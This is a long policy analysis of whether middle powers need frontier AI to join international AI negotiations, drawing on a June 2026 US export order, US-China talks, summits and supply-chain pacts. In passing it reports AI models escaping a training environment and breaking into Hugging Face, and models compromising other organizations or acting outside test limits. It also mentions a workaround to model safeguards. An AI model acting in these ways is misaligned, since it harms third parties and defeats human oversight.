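# Building AI capability to earn a seat at the negotiating table

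## What is the argument that a state must build AI to be heard?

Building AI capability to earn a seat at the negotiating table is a strategy proposed for states without a leading AI developer. The argument is that the United States and China, home to the companies with the most capable models, will bargain seriously over AI only with governments that have advanced AI of their own to limit. On this view, a state that wants a say in the rules must train such models itself or pay a domestic company to do so. People have reasoned this way about weapons before. Supporters of the British and French nuclear forces said the bomb gave their countries a voice in arms control, and in 1979 NATO prepared to deploy new missiles while offering to limit them by treaty.

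A frontier AI program is an effort to train models that match the most capable in the world at the time. A fast follower is a developer that stays a steady distance behind the frontier, usually some months. A middle power is a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that hosts no frontier developer. In practice, the term covers states other than the United States and China that want a say, such as Canada, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the larger members of the European Union. By these definitions, only the United States hosts frontier developers today, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Chinese companies are fast followers. Writers on the subject still group China with the United States. The two countries command a large share of the world's top AI researchers, computing power and investment, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and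 two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

### The June 2026 cut-off

An American export order in June 2026 gave the debate much of its present urgency. Since early April Anthropic had been sharing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that excels at finding security flaws in software, with about 50 organizations under a scheme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an extension to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. It names no countries, but TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeated a Financial Times list that included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models that share one underlying system. Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against misuse, went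 to the public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it suspended access to both new models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) identified the order as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have found a way round the safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus.

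The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the two powers that the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had to read both broadly. It had never before treated an AI model as a controlled item in its own right, and it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software does not count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called it odd to base a ban on foreigners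 in general on a rule about users from a defined set of countries.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), published by Deutsche Welle, reports that in the same weeks the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

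Washington's order cutting off foreign access named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Winter-Levy and co-authors describe the order more broadly, as ending all foreign access to Mythos less than two weeks after allies had gained it. They are right about the interval, which was ten days, but the partners who joined on 2 June did so to use Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. The only certain loss for foreign users was access to Anthropic's newest public model and its newest restricted one. They could infer that their access to the other models was also insecure, since a similar order could presumably cover any of them.

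Anton Leicht, a Carnegie researcher who writes about AI and middle powers, saw the order as a domestic measure with no foreign policy behind it. In *The Moonshot*, an essay from the days after the order, Leicht (2026) argues that Washington was worried about cybersecurity at home and export controls were the strongest tool available. Nobody seriously considered the effect abroad, in this account, and the allies were collateral damage. Later testimony fits that reading. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). So there was presumably no formal stage at which American diplomats could have spoken up for Canada or Japan.

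### Being present, having leverage, securing access

The phrase "a seat at the table" combines three things, and a state can have any of them without the others, so it is imprecise to conclude from June that middle powers need one.

The most literal meaning of a seat is being present, as the presidents of Brazil and France and the prime minister of India were when they posed with other leaders at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In the strict sense, a seat means being a party to a negotiation, rather than being consulted or hearing about it afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was among the organizations that spent the weeks before Fable's release trying to break its safeguards. Three days after the release, Washington's order shut out British users along with everyone else. Anthropic's consultation with the institute had given Britain no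 part in that decision.

Leverage is the ability to change what another party agrees to by offering or withholding something it cares about. The Netherlands has leverage because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, which American AI developers cannot do without. The country has this leverage without a frontier model of its own, and would still have it if nobody invited it to any talks.

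Access is permission to use another country's models or chips. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was about to let ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, use Mythos. The company told the European Commission over a weekend. ENISA was roughly in the position of a favored customer, since a private firm in California had chosen to give it access.

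The disruption in June was a loss of access. A capable domestic model would have spared a Canadian bank or a Japanese power company some of that disruption, but it would not have changed American policy. A government could also win a place in a future negotiation while still renting its models from the United States. Anyone who argues for a national program should therefore say whether it is meant to secure access, influence over American policy, or a place in negotiations, because the money might buy one without the others.

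### The argument in premises

The claim that a state must build AI in order to be heard needs four premises:

1. The talks that matter admit only states that have something to restrain.
2. A frontier program gives a state that something.
3. The state can afford such a program.
4. Being admitted changes what the talks produce.

The argument assumes that building frontier AI is the only way for a state to get a seat at the negotiating table. If a government can also get one by controlling part of the chip supply, speaking for a large market or bringing expertise the others lack, then a frontier program is an option rather than a requirement.

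June 2026 offers little evidence about whom governments admit to negotiations, because no talks between governments decided anything. Leicht mentions foreign attempts to protest or negotiate, and thinks they rested on the mistaken assumption that something so bad for foreigners must be about them. The US government did negotiate with Anthropic, for a little over two weeks. Amazon, whose researchers had reported the weakness in the safeguards, also had a part in the negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique and promised the government expanded early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. Anthropic had a model to restrain and got a hearing, which suggests that a state with its own model might get one too. The parallel is weak, however, because Anthropic was an American company under an American order and the government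 had to deal with it one way or another, which would not be true of a foreign state.

The episode better supports the premise that a frontier program gives a state something to restrain. Washington treated a commercial product that had been on sale for three days as a national security matter. The state owned no part of the models and had only sent a letter, but they were off by the end of the same Friday. A government can evidently restrain even a private developer that it hosts, so it has something to offer in a negotiation.

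A state might treat its AI program as a bargaining chip, a capability it builds or keeps so that it can give it up or limit it in return for a concession. Or it might treat the program as something closer to an independent deterrent, a nuclear force that a state can use on its own decision, as Britain and France each say theirs is. A government gets value from a bargaining chip by being willing to part with it, and from a deterrent by refusing to. Advocates of a national AI program seldom say which they have in mind, but a permanent program, which continues whether or not the negotiation succeeds, is hard to describe as a bargaining chip.

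It is also unclear how close to the frontier a state would have to come. When Anthropic reran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models, Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese fast follower, found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic had a stake in that result because it was arguing that Fable had revealed nothing dangerous. If the result is right, a non-American model some way behind the best already had the ability that prompted the American order. In that case, an American restriction alone could not have contained the ability, and such situations give one government a reason to talk to another.

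The same finding can be used to argue against building. Winter-Levy and co-authors use the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, many developers have similar systems, so one more government offering to restrain its own adds very little. Restraint at the frontier is much more valuable when the premium is large, but a state must reach the frontier before it can offer any. A national program therefore looks most useful for bargaining when the premium is large, which is also when it would be hardest to build.

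The June order has no bearing on whether a state can afford to build frontier AI. Leicht's rough estimate of the cost is $500 billion over four years, which he thinks no single middle power could fund. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise argues that none can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. If they are right, a group of states would have to build the AI together. Canada would then share a seat with its partners and would first have to agree with them on what to say. Leicht guesses that a well-run project might deploy a frontier model within about two years of launch if things go well, so the argument also rests on an unstated assumption that the talks will still be open by then.

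The events of June also don't support the premise that being admitted to talks changes the outcome. The official who spoke to Axios linked the lockdown to a reported flaw in the safeguards and to American agencies not being ready. A rival model in Toronto or Paris would have changed neither. It would have made the cut-off less harmful by providing an alternative supply, but a state would have that benefit with or without a place in any talks.

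So the episode solidly supports one of the four premises, by showing that governments consider these models worth restraining and can restrain the ones they host. It is much stronger evidence for a related claim, that depending on American models is risky. People often make the two claims together, and those who want middle powers to build their own AI have mostly argued that dependence is risky.

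### Who argues for building, and in what words

In a speech to the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged countries of Canada's rank to join forces and warned that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu" (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*). The line is now used as a slogan in arguments about AI, but the speech was about the decay of the international order in general, including tariffs, supply chains, Greenland and Ukraine. Carney mentioned AI twice. He listed it among the sectors in which Canada was fast-tracking investment, and he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not be forced to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centers.

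In context, the remark is an argument for middle powers to work together. Carney said that a middle power that deals one-to-one with a hegemon negotiates from weakness and takes what it is offered. He proposed "variable geometry", a different coalition for each issue. He also warned against every country raising its own walls, since "collective investments in resilience are cheaper than everyone building their own fortresses". A country that builds a frontier AI program alone is doing something close to what Carney warned against. But other passages emphasize national power. Carney said great powers can go it alone for now because they have the market size, military capacity and leverage to dictate terms, and that Canada was no longer relying only on the strength of its values but also on "the value of our strength". Someone who wanted to build a frontier model for diplomatic reasons could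 cite these passages, but would still have to show that AI models in particular provide that kind of strength.

Nine months later Canada did put money into a developer. On 29 October 2026, Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) set out a plan to take an equity stake of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds AI systems for businesses and governments. Carney called it "an investment in choice, in security" and spoke of being able to build, adopt and govern AI "on our own terms". The stated benefits were control over where sensitive data is held and who can see it, at least 1,000 technical jobs by 2030, and at least $1.7 billion of additional computing infrastructure in Canada. These benefits support a case for dependable access to AI, through a supplier that Washington would find harder to cut off.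 Cohere is not a frontier program either, on the definition above, and Leicht names it among the companies that have come nowhere near parity with the leading labs.

Even David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, put the case in terms of dependence. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, published in November 2026, he said Canada does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border". The accompanying article describes Canadian policy as a theory of how a middle power exercises leverage over a technology that few develop and many use. The policy's three tracks are building sovereign capacity, legislating against specific harms, and forming coalitions issue by issue. The diplomatic work falls mainly to the coalitions. The article notes that computing power Canada owns is harder for a foreign government to restrict,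 but that there will be less of it and it will probably cost more than renting from American firms.

Lindsay Newman, an associate fellow at the London think tank Chatham House, thinks the picture of states around a negotiating table is out of date. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private companies got there before the middle powers did. When President Trump gave a state dinner for Xi Jinping in September, the guests included many chief executives and financiers. The objection has some force against the premise about who gets admitted, and Anthropic's two weeks of bargaining in June could serve as an example. But it has less force than Newman wants, because the same episode began when a cabinet secretary's letter took the company's best product off the market overnight, and the company complied while publicly disagreeing. Firms may have better access to negotiations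 than Canada does, but at least in that case the government was still in control.

Winter-Levy and co-authors list several strategies under discussion: sovereign models, pooled frontier projects, chokepoints in the supply chain, fast adoption, and bets on a new technical direction. They recommend finding leverage at a chokepoint, which they judge useful in almost every future they consider, and most useful where AI most threatens a middle power's standing. A state that followed this advice would need something that frontier developers depend on, so that they would lose by cutting the state off, and a rival model is not the obvious candidate.

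### Leicht's two positions

*The Moonshot* makes the fullest case for building a frontier program. Leicht's argument assumes that the best AI systems confer a decisive economic and military advantage over the second best, and that the American government is so volatile that no ally can rely on its permission to use them. If both are true, a country either owns a frontier system or depends on those that do. Leicht says no one disputes this logic. The critics, among whom he counts himself, dispute the assumptions because fast followers may prove good enough, Washington may prove manageable, or the current technical approach may stall and let others catch up. But he thinks the evidence has been shifting in favor of the assumptions, and that sceptics dismissed them too readily.

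Leicht then sets out a detailed plan for a joint project of the European Union, Canada and Australia, which Britain, Japan and South Korea could join if they change their minds. He offers it both to readers who will take it as a plan and to those who will take it as a reductio ad absurdum, and he expects that in the real world "none of this will happen". He is scornful of half measures, including a publicly funded fast follower. He argues that if Washington blocks access to frontier models, a model some months behind is no substitute, and if it does not, importing is cheaper. This argument is persuasive about access but less conclusive about bargaining, since others may make concessions to see even a model behind the frontier restrained.

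Leicht expects the United States to try to stop the coalition's project by refusing to sell it chips. The coalition would respond by threatening to withhold what American chipmaking needs from abroad, such as lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian states joined, memory chips. He calls this the coercion shield and acknowledges that it would tie up the middle powers' best existing leverage, which they could no longer use to secure access to American models or play Washington off against Beijing. On this account, a frontier program uses up leverage for years before it could produce any, which is a problem for the argument that states should build AI to gain leverage.

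Leicht's earlier essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, seems at first to contradict the project. It tells advocates of AI safety, people who work to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, to give up on using middle powers to influence how the United States and China develop it. The EU's AI Act was supposed to bind foreign developers because they want access to the European market, but its enforcement has slipped repeatedly, and developers who find a rule too annoying can ask the American administration for help. Leicht suspects that most of the people with power over the technology never noticed a call at the United Nations for "red lines" on AI. Two safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, concluded that real pressure would require middle powers to threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure, which Leicht considers an honest answer but a politically impossible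 one. He argues that outside regulation worked best while few people were watching, and now everybody is. He sees no way that the US government "lets any other country dictate what it does on AI".

The earlier essay is about influence over what Americans and Chinese build, which is the purpose of a seat and leverage, while *The Moonshot* is about having a frontier model to use when the Americans withdraw theirs. Both start from the premise that outsiders cannot steer the American government. The earlier essay concludes that middle powers should look after themselves by defending against misuse and protecting their economies. *The Moonshot* considers what they would need to do if they also lost access to American models. Leicht can consistently think that nobody abroad will change American AI policy and that, if things get bad enough, somebody abroad should build a frontier model as a replacement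 for influence over Washington.

The coercion shield is in some tension with the earlier essay, which called the use of chip-supply leverage economically suicidal. The shield works only if a threat moves Washington, or moves the chipmaker Nvidia to lobby on the coalition's behalf. But the earlier essay was about countries trying to halt AI development altogether, whereas the shield is meant only to keep America selling chips, and Leicht calls even that a highly risky bet.

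The earlier essay leaves one opening for the argument about being heard. Leicht writes that if middle powers somehow reached "a position of strength", they might affect AI development after all and become a third center of gravity. He says they would get there through the uncompromising pursuit of national interest, but does not say that this requires a frontier model. The assumptions of *The Moonshot* do not fill the gap either. The case for owning a model is strongest if no economic incentive or mutual dependence binds the American administration. Such an administration would also be a poor negotiating partner, since it could break whatever it signed. As Washington's behavior worsens, a middle power therefore has more need for its own model but should expect less in return for offering to limit it.

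## Who has been in the room when governments negotiated over AI?

The argument for building AI capability assumes that the talks that matter are open only to states with capability of their own to restrain. That fits the talks between the United States and China, but dozens of countries without a leading AI developer have taken part in other talks, including one set that China could not join. Most of these wider talks have produced no binding commitments, though the talks between the United States and China have produced almost none either.

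### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

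China and the United States returned to the subject after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and said they needed to work together as "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His statement comes close to official confirmation that AI capability earns a seat at the table, and people who want a middle power to build that capability can fairly quote it.

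The first exchange took place in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for a round of trade talks. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the American side proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents relevant to national security. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) gave the official Chinese description of the exchange as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

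Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and at the end of it the two governments issued statements that agree on substance but use different terms. They set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Neither government promised to limit a model. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced both leaders would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) compares the two texts and shows that the Chinese one keeps to "AI". Stan also noted that the White House had not defined an incident.

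Both governments had reasons to want the line. Each hosts companies whose AI systems had got loose, so each had something to restrain. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, from the German Marshall Fund, lists the summer's accidents. A group of OpenAI models escaped in July from the environment where the company was training them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organizations, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot also acted outside the limits of its tests.

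On 11 November Bessent said that the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. That may have been the exchange promised for November, or only an announcement of it. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him at greater length as saying that AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions". The word "major" could leave out many military actions. An American official's television interview is also a weak basis for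 an international commitment, and more than a week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

A country need not train the best AI models to be worth including in an agreement on how armed forces use AI. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, two years before Biden and Xi did. Britain and France took part because they have nuclear weapons, not because of their AI companies.

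Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, and Stan reports that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern it. A government thinking of building AI capability to join the talks should worry about this at least as much as about who is invited, because it might spend a great deal to join talks that one of the two current participants has said must not produce common rules.

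In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) complained that the rest of the world, Europe included, "is not part of the conversation". "N-2" means everyone except the two leaders. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had on 16 September endorsed slowing frontier development, and eight member states had backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. García Herrero thinks this was ignored at the summit. She describes Europe as a large economy far behind in computing power and frontier models, and warns that "rules without leverage are not governance".

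Europe was absent, but it is less clear that a frontier model would have changed the outcome. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for the same slowdown, and the heads of several rival frontier developers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, had endorsed it. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same. Companies are not states, so France or Germany might have got further with a frontier model than Amodei did. Still, even American firms with frontier models and easy access to the president did not get a slowdown agreed.

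### The summits and the United Nations

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed its declaration. They recognized that the most capable models could do serious harm and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks. The signatories included Kenya, Chile and Rwanda as well as the United States and China. All of them had a seat in the strict sense that they were parties to the text.

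On the second day, a smaller group of governments met the leading companies and agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The group included Canada, Italy and Singapore but not China, which already had some of the strongest AI developers outside the United States. At least on that day, admission depended more on being a trusted partner of the host than on having models to test.

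The later summits followed a similar pattern. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments, including Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and Zhipu of China. In Paris in February 2025, China was among about sixty signatories of a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. In New Delhi in February 2026, dozens of countries endorsed another voluntary declaration, including both the United States and China. None of the four declarations creates an obligation that one government could enforce against another. Countries needed an invitation from the host to attend, and the hosts invited widely.

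At the United Nations, states can join talks on AI without an invitation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both are limited to civilian uses of AI. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and write reports that may inform policy but may not prescribe it. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against. Middle powers therefore have a seat at the UN, but the United States, whose companies matter most, has made clear that it does not want the institution to do much.

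The Security Council discussed AI during the week of Xi's visit. It heard from Amodei, Altman, Yoshua Bengio (a Canadian computer scientist whom Roytburg names as a co-chair of the panel), and Pakistan's foreign minister. Pakistan had a place because other states had elected it to the Council. The minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", which Roytburg reads as criticism of American controls on chip exports. Roytburg also noticed that when Xi spoke the next day of keeping AI under human control, his words closely matched what speakers had told the Council. The Chinese government had used nearly the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, so the speakers may well have borrowed it from China, rather than outsiders influencing a country that builds AI.

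Non-builders have had more success with binding law at the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union. Its 2024 convention was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, count eleven states from outside the organization that helped negotiate it, five of them Latin American and the rest high-income. They included the United States but not China. The convention requires the states that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves out national defense and sets no limit on how capable a model may be. The participants could agree on a binding text partly because it required so little of frontier AI companies.

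In July 2026 China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. García Herrero describes it as centered on open-source models and the developing world. Its members, including Pakistan, did not need a frontier AI program to join.

### The supply-chain declaration

The corresponding American group is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centers that AI depends on. *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, records that seven countries signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories. India joined on the last day of its AI summit, sooner than Bhandari had expected (*India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026).

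On 15 November, at a retreat in San Francisco, a smaller group signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department named ten governments in its press release, and The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. A Jiji Press report, *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), also counts ten. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) followed the Financial Times in counting nine, which is probably a mistake or an early count.

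According to the State Department, the ten agree that economic security is fundamental to national security. They adopt a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and commit to working together to protect both. Jiji described the declaration as a message to China, four days before the Shenzhen meeting.

Nine of the ten host no frontier developer, which makes this the clearest case against the idea that only countries that build frontier AI get in. They probably got in because of other things they have. Japan and South Korea make memory chips and chip materials, Australia mines critical minerals, and the two Gulf states have energy and money to invest. Washington wants to keep such resources away from Chinese competitors and needs these countries' cooperation to do it.

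A strong position in the supply chain does not guarantee a place either. The Netherlands, home of the lithography machine maker ASML, already belonged to Pax Silica in June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), but it was not among the ten. Canada has critical minerals and a national AI company, but Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism of the initiative for excluding Canada and Mexico, and for being unfocused and non-binding. The United States chooses whom to invite, and good relations with the administration seem to be one of the conditions.

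Governments that signed Pax Silica lost access to AI anyway, which illustrates the complaint that it binds nobody. In the Government of Lithuania's published copy of the founding declaration, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Britain, Japan and South Korea had signed it six months before the June order cut their users off. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) records that the Commission signed for the EU on 25 June. The order was still in force that day.

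### What Britain's institute has bought

Britain's AI Security Institute is a test of whether a state can earn standing by examining models instead of building them. The government founded it in 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute tests the leading American models by agreement with their developers, sometimes before release. No British-owned firm builds comparable models, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company.

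The institute has given Britain information that few governments without a domestic AI developer get first-hand. In July 2026 it published an account of tests in which AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues reported nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

The institute also has some influence over developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they strengthened their safeguards after its testers found ways around them. This influence lasts only as long as the companies want the help. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, no jurisdiction they surveyed legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, so a company that disliked the institute's findings could stop sending it models.

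It is harder to find a case where the institute gave Britain a say in talks between governments. Britain has no part in the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to open for AI incidents, although it had nineteen incidents of its own to report. Testing Fable 5 did not exempt British users from the June cut-off. Britain did sign the San Francisco Declaration, but so did Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which were presumably not invited for their skill at testing models.

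The best case for a diplomatic return is that other governments use the institute's work. It has provided the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review chaired by Bengio and commissioned by the summit countries. Schwab and colleagues argue that middle powers acting individually cannot write treaties that constrain frontier companies, but can build the "operational machinery" around such treaties. If Washington and Beijing ever agreed on a limit, someone would have to determine whether a model had crossed it, and British testers would have had years of practice. But they would be there as experts, which is closer to being consulted than to having a seat in the negotiations.

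Researchers at Chatham House are more pessimistic about how soon that could happen. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, they argue that three obstacles block serious global coordination: private firms hold the data on what models can do, rivalry rules out binding commitments, and institutions cannot enforce anything. Coordination becomes feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where there are existing institutions to build on. If they are right, the British institute would mostly be useful after such a crisis, though it already reduces the first obstacle a little by giving at least one government its own data on what models can do.

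Most middle powers have less than Britain to bring to a negotiation. Schwab and colleagues searched the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and almost all the bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on what they find. This weakens the hope that a government could be heard in negotiations by regulating a large market, since foreign developers and their governments will bargain only over binding rules.

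The EU is the main exception, and researchers disagree about how far its rules reach. One view in the survey's literature review is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply fuller paperwork in Europe, so European law changes only the documents. Others answer that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, which would be expensive to customize for each market, so companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide. If the second view is right, Brussels has gained influence over American companies through regulation rather than by building AI. But Brussels would still only have influence over companies, and García Herrero's point was that the two presidents paid no attention to it.

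### What Mistral has done for France

France is the obvious country to compare with Britain, because it has hosted a summit and has Mistral, a Paris company that trains general-purpose models. Mistral is not a frontier developer by the usual definitions. Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in a Californian law, which covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They treat France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral and Cohere fall below that threshold on estimated computing power. France can therefore show how a national developer some distance behind the frontier affects a state's standing. Most middle powers could hope to have a developer like that within a few years.

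There is little sign that Mistral has changed how Washington treats France. Vice President JD Vance came to the Paris summit, criticized European regulation, and left without signing the statement. The June order applied to French users as it did to any others. France is not on The National's list of Pax Silica members, which includes Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, and was not among the ten in San Francisco. France may have preferred to stay out, so its absence is weak evidence of a snub, but it is no evidence of special treatment. China signed the Paris statement, but it had also signed at Bletchley, where the host country had no company comparable to Mistral.

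Mistral affected what France asked for in one negotiation. In late 2023, as the EU settled the text of its AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding rules for general-purpose models, and French officials were open about wanting to protect companies like Mistral. France already had a seat in those talks as a member state, and having a developer gave it a reason to use that seat to ask for looser rules. A middle power that wants to build a model so that it can argue for restraint should expect its own companies, and the ministers who funded them, to oppose that restraint.

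### Which states got in

The main forums differ more in whom they admit than in what they require.

| Forum | Participants | Binding force | Apparent ticket of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | The United States and China | Political promises to talk, to open an incident channel and to keep humans in major military decisions | Leading AI developers, or great-power status |
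| AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | Dozens of states, plus companies | None; voluntary declarations | The host's invitation |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | All member states; forty experts | None | UN membership; for the panel, expertise |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | The organization's members and eleven other states | Binding on states that ratify it | Membership, or joining the negotiations from outside |
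| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | A commitment to cooperate | Something useful to the AI supply chain, and Washington's trust |

Only the first row supports the premise, and it cannot show that AI capability got China into the room. There are only two builders, both great powers, and they have been talking about AI for less than three years. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the statements that created the incident channel also dealt with tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods, coal, rare earths, fentanyl ingredients, Iran and communication between the two militaries. China can withhold rare earths that American industry needs, and that alone would have got Xi a state visit.

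Looking at who was left out helps only a little. The European Union, which has an economy about as large as China's but no frontier developer, was not in the room, as the premise predicts. But the EU also has no army and often lacks a common position. Russia, which has a nuclear arsenal comparable to America's but no leading AI company, was also absent, though its war in Ukraine might be enough to explain that. A country of Britain's or Canada's weight with its own frontier model would be an informative case, but so far there isn't one.

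## What would a frontier program cost, and is there a cheaper way in?

No middle power has a frontier model, partly because of the cost. Leicht's *The Moonshot* estimates that a joint project by the European Union, Canada and Australia would cost about $500 billion over four years. Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centers and that his numbers "might be off by a lot", but he is reasonably confident about the order of magnitude. The true figure could be $250 billion or $1 trillion, and either would be far more than any middle power is spending on a model now.

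### The $500 billion estimate

The items that Leicht prices separately add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | $275 billion to $300 billion |
| Political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power at the start | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
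| Use of foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

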